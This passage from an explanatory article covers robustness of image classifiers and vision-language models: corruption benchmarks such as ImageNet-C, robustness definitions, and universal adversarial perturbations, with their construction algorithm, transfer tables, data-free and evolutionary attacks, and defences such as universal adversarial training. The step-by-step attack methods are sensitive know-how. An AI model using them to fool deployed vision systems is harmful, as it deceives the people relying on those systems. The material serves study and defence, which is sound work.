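# Image corruption and adversarial perturbation benchmarks for the robustness of vision models

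## What it means for a vision model to be robust

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a label, a description or an answer to a question about it. Its robustness is the degree to which that output stays correct, or at least unchanged, when something alters the image. Often the alteration has an ordinary cause, such as sensor noise in poor light, fog or JPEG compression, and researchers call it a common corruption. An attacker can also use a model to compute an adversarial perturbation, a small pattern of pixel changes that makes a model err. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces research on these perturbations to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for people to notice could change the predictions of deep neural networks. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark for common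 corruptions on large photographs, followed in 2018–2019.

### Images, labels and networks

*Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Farias and Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes a greyscale picture as a rectangular array of pixels, each holding a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. An 800 by 600 colour photograph, the example in Li, Johnson and Yeung's (2017) lecture slides, therefore contains 1.44 million numbers. Many papers divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A noise level of 0.1 then means about 25 steps on the original scale.

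An image classifier is a function f that maps such an array, x, to one label from a fixed list (dog, cat, truck, plane). Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images for which f(x) equals the correct label y. Altering an image means changing the numbers in x. Sensor noise adds a random number to each entry, while an adversarial perturbation adds a chosen one.

Robustness research often uses two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its colour images are only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, so experiments need little compute.

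Most early results concern convolutional networks, such as AlexNet (2012) and the later ResNet family. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights across the image in many stacked layers, so later layers combine information from wider areas. The design itself guarantees that each step uses only a small area of its input and that a shifted object produces a shifted response.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the sequence much as a language model processes words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image becomes a sequence of 196 vectors. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, so it needs many training images. When trained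 on ImageNet alone, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, and it matched or outperformed them only with 14 to 300 million training images.

### Encoders and vision-language models

A vision model without the last step, the choice of a label, is a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors for a later part of a system to use. The best-known one is CLIP, from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of a true pair point in similar directions, while those of the roughly one billion mismatched pairs point apart. CLIP can then classify images with no further training.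 The text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and CLIP chooses the class whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 this way, without using any of ImageNet's training images.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text. It usually has three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, which shows these parts in their simplest form. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a set of vectors Z. LLaVA's projector, a single matrix W, converts them into H = WZ, vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes H together with the question and writes the answer. The encoder and projector make up the vision branch, which ends where the image vectors join the text vectors.

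The three parts can differ enormously in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) assembled a system with an encoder of about 400 million parameters, a projector of 50 million and a language model, GLM-5.2, of 743 billion. The vision branch makes up less than 0.1% of the total. These proportions are extreme, but encoders generally account for a small share of a VLM's parameters, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders.

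Developers also often leave the encoder unchanged. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout and trained only the projector and the language model. Lee and colleagues froze the language model as well. When noise alters a frozen encoder's output, only the later parts of the model can learn to compensate.

### Measuring the size of a change

To speak of a "small" perturbation one needs a measure of size, and two are in common use. Take a greyscale image of four pixels, (100, 150, 200, 50), and suppose it turns into (103, 150, 196, 50). The change, usually written δ, is (3, 0, −4, 0). Its L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring the sign, which is 4. The two can rank changes differently:

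| Change to the four pixels | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 8, 0) | 8 | 8 |

An L-infinity limit allows an attacker to change every pixel slightly, while an L2 limit also allows a large change concentrated in a few places. The gap between the two norms grows with image size. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8 steps out of 255, a common limit in attack experiments, the L-infinity norm is 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale and the L2 norm is 1.74.

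Attackers nearly always work under a limit on the norm of the perturbation, which keeps it hard to notice. But norms are a crude measure of what people notice. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can produce a perturbation with a large norm, even though most viewers can't see the change. Fog and blur usually far exceed the limits used in adversarial research, although people still recognise the objects easily.

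### Three definitions of robustness

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, defines three notions of robustness that later work has largely kept. In each definition, P is the share of test images for which the statement in brackets holds.

Corruption robustness is average accuracy over a set of corruptions c:

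average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

In principle, the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so benchmark designers choose a list of corruptions and give each type equal weight. ImageNet-C's headline score, mean corruption error, is this kind of average.

Perturbation robustness is the stability of the prediction under slight changes ε, such as a tilt of a degree or a faint layer of noise:

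average over ε of P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) )

Prediction stability measures whether a model's output stays the same when an image is perturbed. It does not take the correct label y into account, so a classifier that returns "cat" for every image gets a perfect score. The flip rate, which measures stability in ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark to ImageNet-C, therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

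Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most damaging change within a small budget b:

minimum over δ, with norm of δ below b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

As Hendrycks and Dietterich print it, the minimum stands outside P, so a single δ has to serve for all images at once. Strictly read, that describes a universal adversarial perturbation, one fixed pattern that changes a model's output on most images. The usual definition gives the attacker more freedom. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case inside the average:

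average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. "Worst-case accuracy" normally means the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every δ within the budget. It can never exceed the accuracy under a single δ shared by all images, because an attacker who can choose a different δ for each image can also reuse the shared one.

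### A toy classifier

Even an ordinary network can have high average accuracy and a worst-case accuracy of zero. The following example adapts a calculation from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose a classifier has to tell daytime photographs from nighttime ones, and each image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The classifier averages these values and returns "day" if the average is above 0.5. If half the test images are day scenes that each average 0.5042, and the other half are night scenes that each average 0.4958, the classifier's clean accuracy is 100%.

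Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value makes the pictures look grainy, but the noise mostly cancels out across 3,072 values, so the average moves by only about 0.0018. This assumes the images are mid-grey, so that no values run off the scale. An error requires a move of 0.0042 in the wrong direction, which happens about once in a hundred draws. Accuracy and prediction stability under noise are therefore both 99%.

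An attacker instead darkens every value of a day image by 0.0043, roughly one step out of 255, and brightens every value of a night image by the same amount. The changes within each image don't cancel, so all the predicted labels flip. Worst-case accuracy is therefore zero at an L2 budget of 0.24, although the random noise that did little harm has a typical L2 norm of 5.54, about 23 times as large. The two adversarial definitions also give different results here. A single pattern applied to all images can darken or brighten them but cannot do both, so it flips the predictions for only the day scenes or only the night scenes, and accuracy falls no lower than 50%.

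Behind the numbers is a formula for any linear classifier, meaning one that compares a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at distance

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution; for μ = 0.01 it equals −2.33, which gives d = 0.23. The number of pixels, n, does not enter. It does enter the typical length of the noise, σ√n, so the mismatch gets worse as images grow, and for a 224 by 224 colour image the noise is about 167 times as long as the fatal perturbation. Better accuracy under noise helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31.

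Neural networks are not linear, so it takes experiments to find out whether this analysis applies to them. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy versions of each test image were misclassified, then searched for the closest error to that image. Most images fell near the line that the linear formula predicts. The search can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter, but the linear case seems to be a reasonable first approximation of real classifiers.

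It does not settle which figure matters. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) report that worst-case measures are commonly criticised for giving too much weight to rare points, and average-case measures for not being demanding enough. They propose a scale between the two, which raises the loss to a power q, averages it, and takes the q-th root. At q = 1 this is the plain average, and as q grows the worst cases dominate. For the day-and-night classifier, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the score under noise is 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2 and 0.63 at q = 10. A low q is probably more relevant for a camera in fog, and a high q for a model facing an attacker.

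### When a small drop is ambiguous

A classifier that returns "cat" for every image loses no accuracy under noise, but its clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet would make the failure obvious. A vision-language model (VLM) is harder to judge. Its language model can often guess an answer from the question and general knowledge, so the VLM can score well above chance without an image. A small drop in accuracy under noise may therefore mean that the vision branch still extracts the information the question requires, or that the answer hardly depended on the image.

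Both cases occur on the same benchmark, MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images at roughly university level. Lee and colleagues tested a version of their system built on the language model GLM-5.3. It answered 62.89% of the questions correctly with clean images and 63.24% with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the level in the toy example. The difference is within sampling error. When they withheld the images, accuracy fell to 41.85%, so the images added about 21 points, and the noise did not detectably reduce that gain.

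*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 532 MMMU-Pro questions under 133 different alterations of the images. Its average accuracy was about half a point higher than with clean images, or two or three questions. But it scored 31.5% with clean images and 24.4% with none, so the images added only about 7 points that the alterations could take away.

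The two experiments used different models and different image changes. One figure comes from a single moderate noise level, while the other is an average over blur, rotation, fog and many other changes. Still, a table that listed only the drop in accuracy would show about zero for both. Only the run without images distinguishes them, and even that run does not explain why noise did not hurt the GLM-5.3 system. The encoder may have filtered out the noise, or the questions may have needed only features of the picture that noise leaves intact.

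## Universal adversarial perturbations, from 2016

Before 2016, researchers computed adversarial perturbations one image at a time, solving a new optimisation problem for each, usually with full access to the network. Some of these perturbations also worked on other networks, but each was computed for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single pattern can work for most images. The attacker computes it once and then adds it to each picture. These barely visible patterns changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the network.

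### Building the pattern

Write v for the pattern. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition caps the pattern's L2 or L-infinity norm at ξ. The second requires the predicted label to change for at least a share 1 − δ of images, where δ is the share that may keep their label, not a perturbation as in the earlier formulas. The probability in the second condition is called the fooling ratio. It does not depend on the correct label, so it also counts images whose wrong prediction the pattern corrects. For that reason, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) report accuracy instead in *Universal Adversarial Training*.

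The algorithm starts with v = 0 and visits a set of images one by one.

1. If adding v already changes the image's label, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, in L2 norm, that takes x + v across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.
3. Add r to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit, project it back, which means replacing it with the closest pattern within the limit. For the L2 norm this shrinks the whole pattern, and for the L-infinity norm it cuts each pixel change back to at most ξ.
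5. After the last image, measure the fooling ratio on the whole set. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise start another pass.

Step 2 has no exact solution for a deep network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated it with DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images that treats the boundary as locally flat and approaches it in a few steps.

Suppose the procedure is run on three images with only two pixel values each, so that a pattern is a pair (a, b). The first image changes its label if a ≥ 3, the second if a + b ≥ 5 and the third if b ≥ 3, and the pattern's L2 norm can be at most 5. Starting from (0, 0), the smallest change that works for the first image is (3, 0). The second image then needs an extra (1, 1), which makes the pattern (4, 1), and the third needs an extra (0, 2), which makes it (4, 3). This pattern changes all three labels, and it is allowed because its norm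 is exactly 5.

With a limit of 4.5, the projection would shrink the pattern to (3.6, 2.7). The third image would go back to its old label, leaving a fooling ratio of two-thirds. That would meet a target of 60%, but a target of 80% would require another pass.

The passes are not guaranteed to reach the target. The algorithm also does not look for the smallest possible pattern, and visiting the images in a different order produces a different pattern. Five patterns for the network GoogLeNet, each from a different order, were nearly perpendicular to one another. Their normalised inner products did not exceed 0.1, whereas identical patterns would have a product of 1.

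### Results on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns for six ImageNet classifiers from 10,000 training images, ten per class, and tested the patterns on the 50,000 validation images. The limit ξ was 10 for the L-infinity norm, on the scale from 0 to 255, and 2,000 for the L2 norm. Both are about 4% of the norm of a typical ImageNet image. Validation fooling ratios ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F under the L-infinity limit, and from 82.0% to 90.3% under the L2 limit. Fooling ratios on the validation images and on the images used to compute the patterns differed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

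A weaker pattern can be computed from far fewer images. A pattern computed from only 500 images, or one for every two classes, still changed GoogLeNet's predicted labels for more than 30% of the validation images.

Later comparisons list lower fooling ratios for the same algorithm. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report 55.0% on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images, compared with 78.9% in the original paper, and 15.9% with 500 images. The number of passes may explain part of the difference, since the algorithm converges slowly. Small differences between ratios from different papers therefore mean little.

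The patterns also fool networks other than the one used to compute them. In the table below, rows show the network used to compute the pattern, and columns show the network attacked. The entries are fooling ratios in per cent under the L-infinity limit. CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet.

| Pattern from | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
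| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

Perturbations transfer best between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but even the weakest pair has a fooling rate of 39.2%. The VGG-19 perturbation changes more than half of the predicted labels on every other network tested, so an attacker can do considerable damage without access to the target network.

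The new labels are concentrated in certain classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class i to class j whenever the pattern moved most images of class i to j. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most of them pointed to a single class. The algorithm isn't designed to produce these dominant labels. The researchers suspect these classes occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

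### Why one pattern works on many images

"Universal adversarial perturbations" gives a geometric explanation for why a single perturbation can change the labels of many images. The smallest push that changes an image's label meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows how the boundary is oriented near that image. The researchers computed this direction for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix N. The singular values of N show how many independent directions the columns effectively span. For a linear classifier with two classes there is only one. If such a classifier separates day from night by brightness, for example, every push either brightens or darkens the whole picture. CaffeNet's singular values fell off quickly, whereas those of randomly drawn directions fall off slowly, so most of the boundary directions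 lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the roughly 150,000 of the image space.

To test this, "Universal adversarial perturbations" uses a random vector of L2 norm 2,000 drawn from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions. This vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of images that had not been used to find the subspace. Random vectors of the same norm from the whole image space changed only 10%, and the universal perturbation changed 85%. The subspace seems to explain a good part of the effect, and it would also explain why a few hundred images are enough to find a usable perturbation. The paper attributes the large gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm, which picks an especially effective direction rather than a random one.

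A later analysis by the same group compared a model with flat decision boundaries to one with curved boundaries and found that positive curvature explained universal patterns better, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021).

A second explanation concerns what the network detects in the pattern. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, fed VGG-19 an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the sum of the two. For each input, they recorded the logits, which are the scores for all 1,000 classes before the network converts them into probabilities. They calculated how strongly the logits of the sum correlated with those of each part. If the correlation with one part is much higher, that part dominates the network's response.

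They first tried the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those, that photograph also had the higher correlation with the sum. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to a photograph, the correlation with the original was 0.91, so the image still dominated. With a targeted UAP, which pushes every image towards a single chosen class (here "sea lion"), the perturbation dominated instead. The logits of the sum correlated with those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. An untargeted UAP dominated less strongly. The network responded to perturbations computed for a single image much as it does to noise, and they produced the wrong label only when added to that image.

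The authors conclude from this that a universal pattern contains strong features of its own, and that the photograph acts as background noise. The correlations alone would be weak evidence, because the detailed plots show one photograph and one target class, with other cases in a supplement. But if photographs are only background, an attacker should also be able to compute a pattern from unrelated ones, and this worked. On GoogLeNet, patterns computed from ImageNet pictures moved 59.9% of the test images to the chosen class, and patterns computed from three other photo collections (MS-COCO, Pascal VOC and Places365) moved 58.9% to 60.0%. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well as substitutes, so the background can't be entirely arbitrary.

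Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, converted a layer's activations into shares that add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is low when a few neurons dominate. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, images with and without a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) produced similar entropy. In the deep layers, images with a UAP produced clearly lower entropy than images without one, close to that of the UAP fed in alone.

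Enlarged sea-lion patterns show shapes that resemble sea lions, which suggests that the network responds to features people would also recognise. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, mainly with a ResNet-18 and ten broad classes made from ImageNet. They cut random patches out of targeted UAPs and found that the patches with the strongest effect also looked most like the target class. UAPs kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the success rate of perturbations made for single images fell to chance level, 10%, after a shift of more than eight pixels.

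Universal perturbations contained less information about the classes than perturbations computed for single images. Park and colleagues assigned each training image a random class, added a perturbation towards that class and trained a new network on the result. Because the labels were random, the network could learn about them only from the perturbations. A network trained with single-image perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained with universal perturbations.

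Targeted patterns also transfer poorly between networks. In tests by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, the sea-lion pattern for ResNet-152 made that network label 70.2% of images "sea lion", but had the same effect on only 0.03% of images with AlexNet, although it changed over half of AlexNet's labels. The pattern acts as a strong sea-lion feature for ResNet-152, but that feature seems to be largely specific to the network.

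The geometric and feature accounts are probably compatible. A direction that raises the score of one class for almost any image is a strong feature, and it also crosses many decision boundaries at once, so dominant labels are consistent with both accounts.

### Attacks without training images

An attacker often lacks the developer's training data. Fast Feature Fool (2017), the first method that needed no images at all, looks for a pattern that strongly activates every layer, which overwhelms the features the network would extract from an image. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey lists its fooling rate as 80.9% on AlexNet but only 43.6% on VGG-19. A 2018 method raised the VGG-19 rate to 72.8% by replacing photographs with synthetic images, made by adjusting noise until the network confidently assigned it to a class. Using unrelated photographs from MS-COCO raised the rate to 91.6%. The survey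 also counts this approach as data-free, although the attacker still needs a collection of real images.

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use only the network's weights. Many image classifiers alternate linear layers, such as convolutions, with simple nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. These nonlinear steps can't enlarge the difference between two inputs, so any amplification has to come from the linear layers. If the k-th linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix Wₖ, it turns an incoming difference dₖ into Wₖdₖ. The direction it amplifies most is the singular vector uₖ that belongs to the largest singular value of Wₖ. Yan and Tian therefore search for the pattern v that maximises

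sum over k of | ⟨dₖ(v), uₖ⟩ |

under the usual limit on v. The pattern then lines up as well as possible with the most amplified direction of every layer at once.

This gives 93.4% on VGG-16 but only 60.4% on GoogLeNet and 65.5% on ResNet-152. The underlying theorem only limits how much a network can amplify a change, so it does not guarantee that the pattern changes any labels.

The attack also works when the attacker knows only part of the network. According to Yan and Tian's abstract, the fooling ratio falls by only 4% when the attacker knows half of the linear layers. That matches the results on AlexNet (94.0% to 90.0%) and GoogLeNet (60.4% to 56.2%), but on VGG-16 the ratio falls from 93.4% to 67.1%.

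### Training against universal patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already tried a simple defence. They computed ten universal patterns for VGG-F and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adding one of the patterns to each image with probability one half. A new pattern computed against the retrained network still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round with ten new patterns, the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first. The network probably adapted to the ten fixed patterns, so an attacker could still compute a different one that worked.

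Shafahi and colleagues let the pattern change during training. Adversarial training in the form proposed by Mądry and colleagues computes the worst perturbation for every single image. Universal adversarial training moves the maximum in their formula outside the average:

minimum over w of [ maximum over v, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε, of the average of L( f(x + v), y ) ]

Here w stands for the network's weights, and ε is the limit on the pattern's magnitude. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a batch of images with the current pattern, then adjusts the pattern to increase the loss. The method carries a single pattern over from batch to batch, so it takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training.

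A faster attack, built to measure the effect, increases the average loss directly by gradient steps. It caps the loss of each image, since otherwise it could raise the average by making the model extremely wrong on a few images. On GoogLeNet, it lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8% in eight minutes. With the same images and number of passes, the 2016 algorithm took nearly three hours and lowered accuracy only to 40.7%.

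Against such attacks, universal training raised AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy from 3.9% to 42.0%. The price was seven points of clean accuracy, which fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the authors compared it with adversarial training on single images, using PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps:

| Training (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Under a universal pattern | Under PGD on each image |
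|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial, per image (PGD) | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |

A network that resists attacks on individual images also resists universal perturbations with the same size limit, but the reverse does not hold. The network trained against universal perturbations loses hardly any accuracy to one, but it misclassifies five of six images when the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each.

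Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, also found ordinary adversarial training surprisingly effective against universal perturbations. In their own version, groups of images share a perturbation during training, which gives high robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, this method takes about 20 times as much computation as ordinary training.

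Democratic Training, the method of Sun and colleagues, builds on their entropy measurements and needs no UAPs and at most 5% of the training data. It alters clean images to lower the entropy in a deep layer, then fine-tunes the network to classify both the altered and the clean versions correctly. Across seven networks, the share of images that a targeted UAP moved to its target class fell from 79.4% to 2.8% on average, while clean accuracy dropped by about two points. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. In a similar comparison, TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, reached 81.6% under attack but lost 11 points of clean accuracy.

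In these tests, Sun and colleagues computed the patterns on the original networks and reused them on the repaired ones. This is easier for the defender than the 2016 test, in which the attacker computed a new pattern against the retrained network.

### Recent attacks

The fooling ratios in the original paper are now out of date. The table compares them with those of newer methods on the same networks, with an L-infinity limit of 10 and full access to the weights. The original method's 93.3% was measured on CaffeNet, which later papers list as AlexNet.

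| Method | Images used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) | 10,000 from ImageNet | 93.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) | MS-COCO photographs | 89.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 |
| Yan and Tian (2025) | none | 94.0 | 60.4 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| DM-UAP (2025) | 10,000 from ImageNet | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 |

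Earlier attacks optimise the pattern against one fixed network. DM-UAP, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, makes the network and images harder to attack before each update to the pattern. For each batch, it slightly adjusts a copy of the network's weights, and then the images, so that the copy classifies the images with more confidence. It then changes the pattern in the direction that most disrupts the adjusted copy's classification of the adjusted images. The permitted adjustments start small and grow over 20 epochs. A pattern that succeeds under these conditions depends less on the particular weights or images used to make it.

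DM-UAP's benefit is greatest when images are scarce. With 500 images, it reaches 88.1% on GoogLeNet and beats the previous best method by about 12 points on average across all pairs of source and target networks.

Progress on transfer is less clear. DM-UAP's pattern for VGG-19 changes 95.5% of labels on VGG-16, where the original paper reported 73.5%. The gain is smaller on GoogLeNet, at 59.9% against 53.6%, and on ResNet-152 the new pattern does slightly worse, at 55.8% against 58.0%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report much lower figures for the 2016 algorithm on these last two networks, 36.6% and 30.5%, so the size of the improvement depends on which baseline is used. Patterns computed on vision transformers also transfer to convolutional networks, with average fooling ratios between 39.5% and 54.6%.

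All these methods need gradients, at least from a substitute network. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use an evolutionary search that needs only the network's outputs. The search keeps a population of 50 candidate patterns and scores each by the errors it causes on a batch of 64 images, minus a penalty if the pattern is too large. It then combines and randomly alters high-scoring patterns to form the next generation. The size limit tightens during the search, and the batch changes every four generations so that the patterns don't work only on a few images.

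After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the pattern lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. The same pattern lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An earlier evolutionary attack had needed 1,408 generations to bring GoogLeNet down to 44.6%, with a far more visible pattern. The gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues is much stronger on GoogLeNet, lowering its accuracy to 19.8%.

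Oddly, the pattern does more damage to ResNet-50 than to GoogLeNet, on which it evolved. Part of the effect may come from noise in general, not from a weakness specific to GoogLeNet. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first-generation pattern, which is essentially random but nearly three times as large as the final one, causes errors on 52% of its batch, compared with 55% in the last generation. The search seems mainly to have made the pattern smaller while keeping its effect. Testing a random pattern of the final size would show how much of the damage is due to evolution.

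## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, 2018–2019

Noise, blur and fog need no attacker, unlike a universal pattern, which someone must compute and add to the image. Before 2018, vision researchers had no common test for these corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of 75 altered copies of ImageNet's validation set, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. Their 2019 paper added ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark for prediction stability.

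### Why an average-case test

By 2018, many vision researchers used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this with speech recognition, where researchers had long concentrated on street noise and background chatter because every microphone picks them up. Vision researchers had studied blurred and noisy images too, but each group chose its own distortions and strengths, which made it easy to select flattering results. Some of those studies found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur did not generalize to other kinds, so testing on a single corruption reveals little about robustness to others.

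Average-case accuracy is also much easier to measure. Running the model on foggy images gives its accuracy under fog. Measured accuracy under attack depends on how good the attack is, so a better attack can lower it years later. Ford and colleagues point out that finding the exact accuracy under attack would require solving an NP-hard problem for every test image. By their count, a third party had confirmed the robustness figures of only one defence among hundreds of papers.

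### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types in four groups. Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the 50,000 validation images. Each group also has an extra corruption that does not count towards the score.

| Group | Test corruptions | Held-out extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
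| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Most of the corruptions have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete particles, and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into specks, can come from bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object.

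A program generates all of them. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the code, with these settings for large images:

- Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale at severity 1, then 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38.
- Contrast moves every value towards the image's average and keeps only 40% of the original difference at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5.
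- Pixelation shrinks the image to 60% of its width at severity 1, or 25% at severity 5, and enlarges it again.
- Fog adds a random cloud pattern, different for each image, and rescales the result.
- Frost blends the image with a random crop from a photograph of frost.

The noise level of 0.1 that Lee and colleagues used on MMMU-Pro is mild by ImageNet-C's standards, between severities 1 and 2.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how models handle corruptions absent from their training data, since people cope easily with unfamiliar photo filters. The 2018 version of the paper therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did. Researchers can train with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise, and can use the four extra corruption types to tune a method before the test.

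The extra corruptions are fairly similar to the test corruptions, however. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a ResNet-50 on speckle noise improved its ImageNet-C score from 76.7 to 68.3 (lower is better). Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from the three noise types, while the score for zoom blur did not change.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10's small images at lower strengths. Gaussian noise, for instance, ranges only from 0.04 to 0.10. CIFAR-10-C takes little compute to run, but its scores are a poor substitute for ImageNet-C's, as they had warned in 2018 that results on such small images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

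### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let E(s,c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) the error rate of AlexNet, which serves as the reference. The corruption error (CE) is

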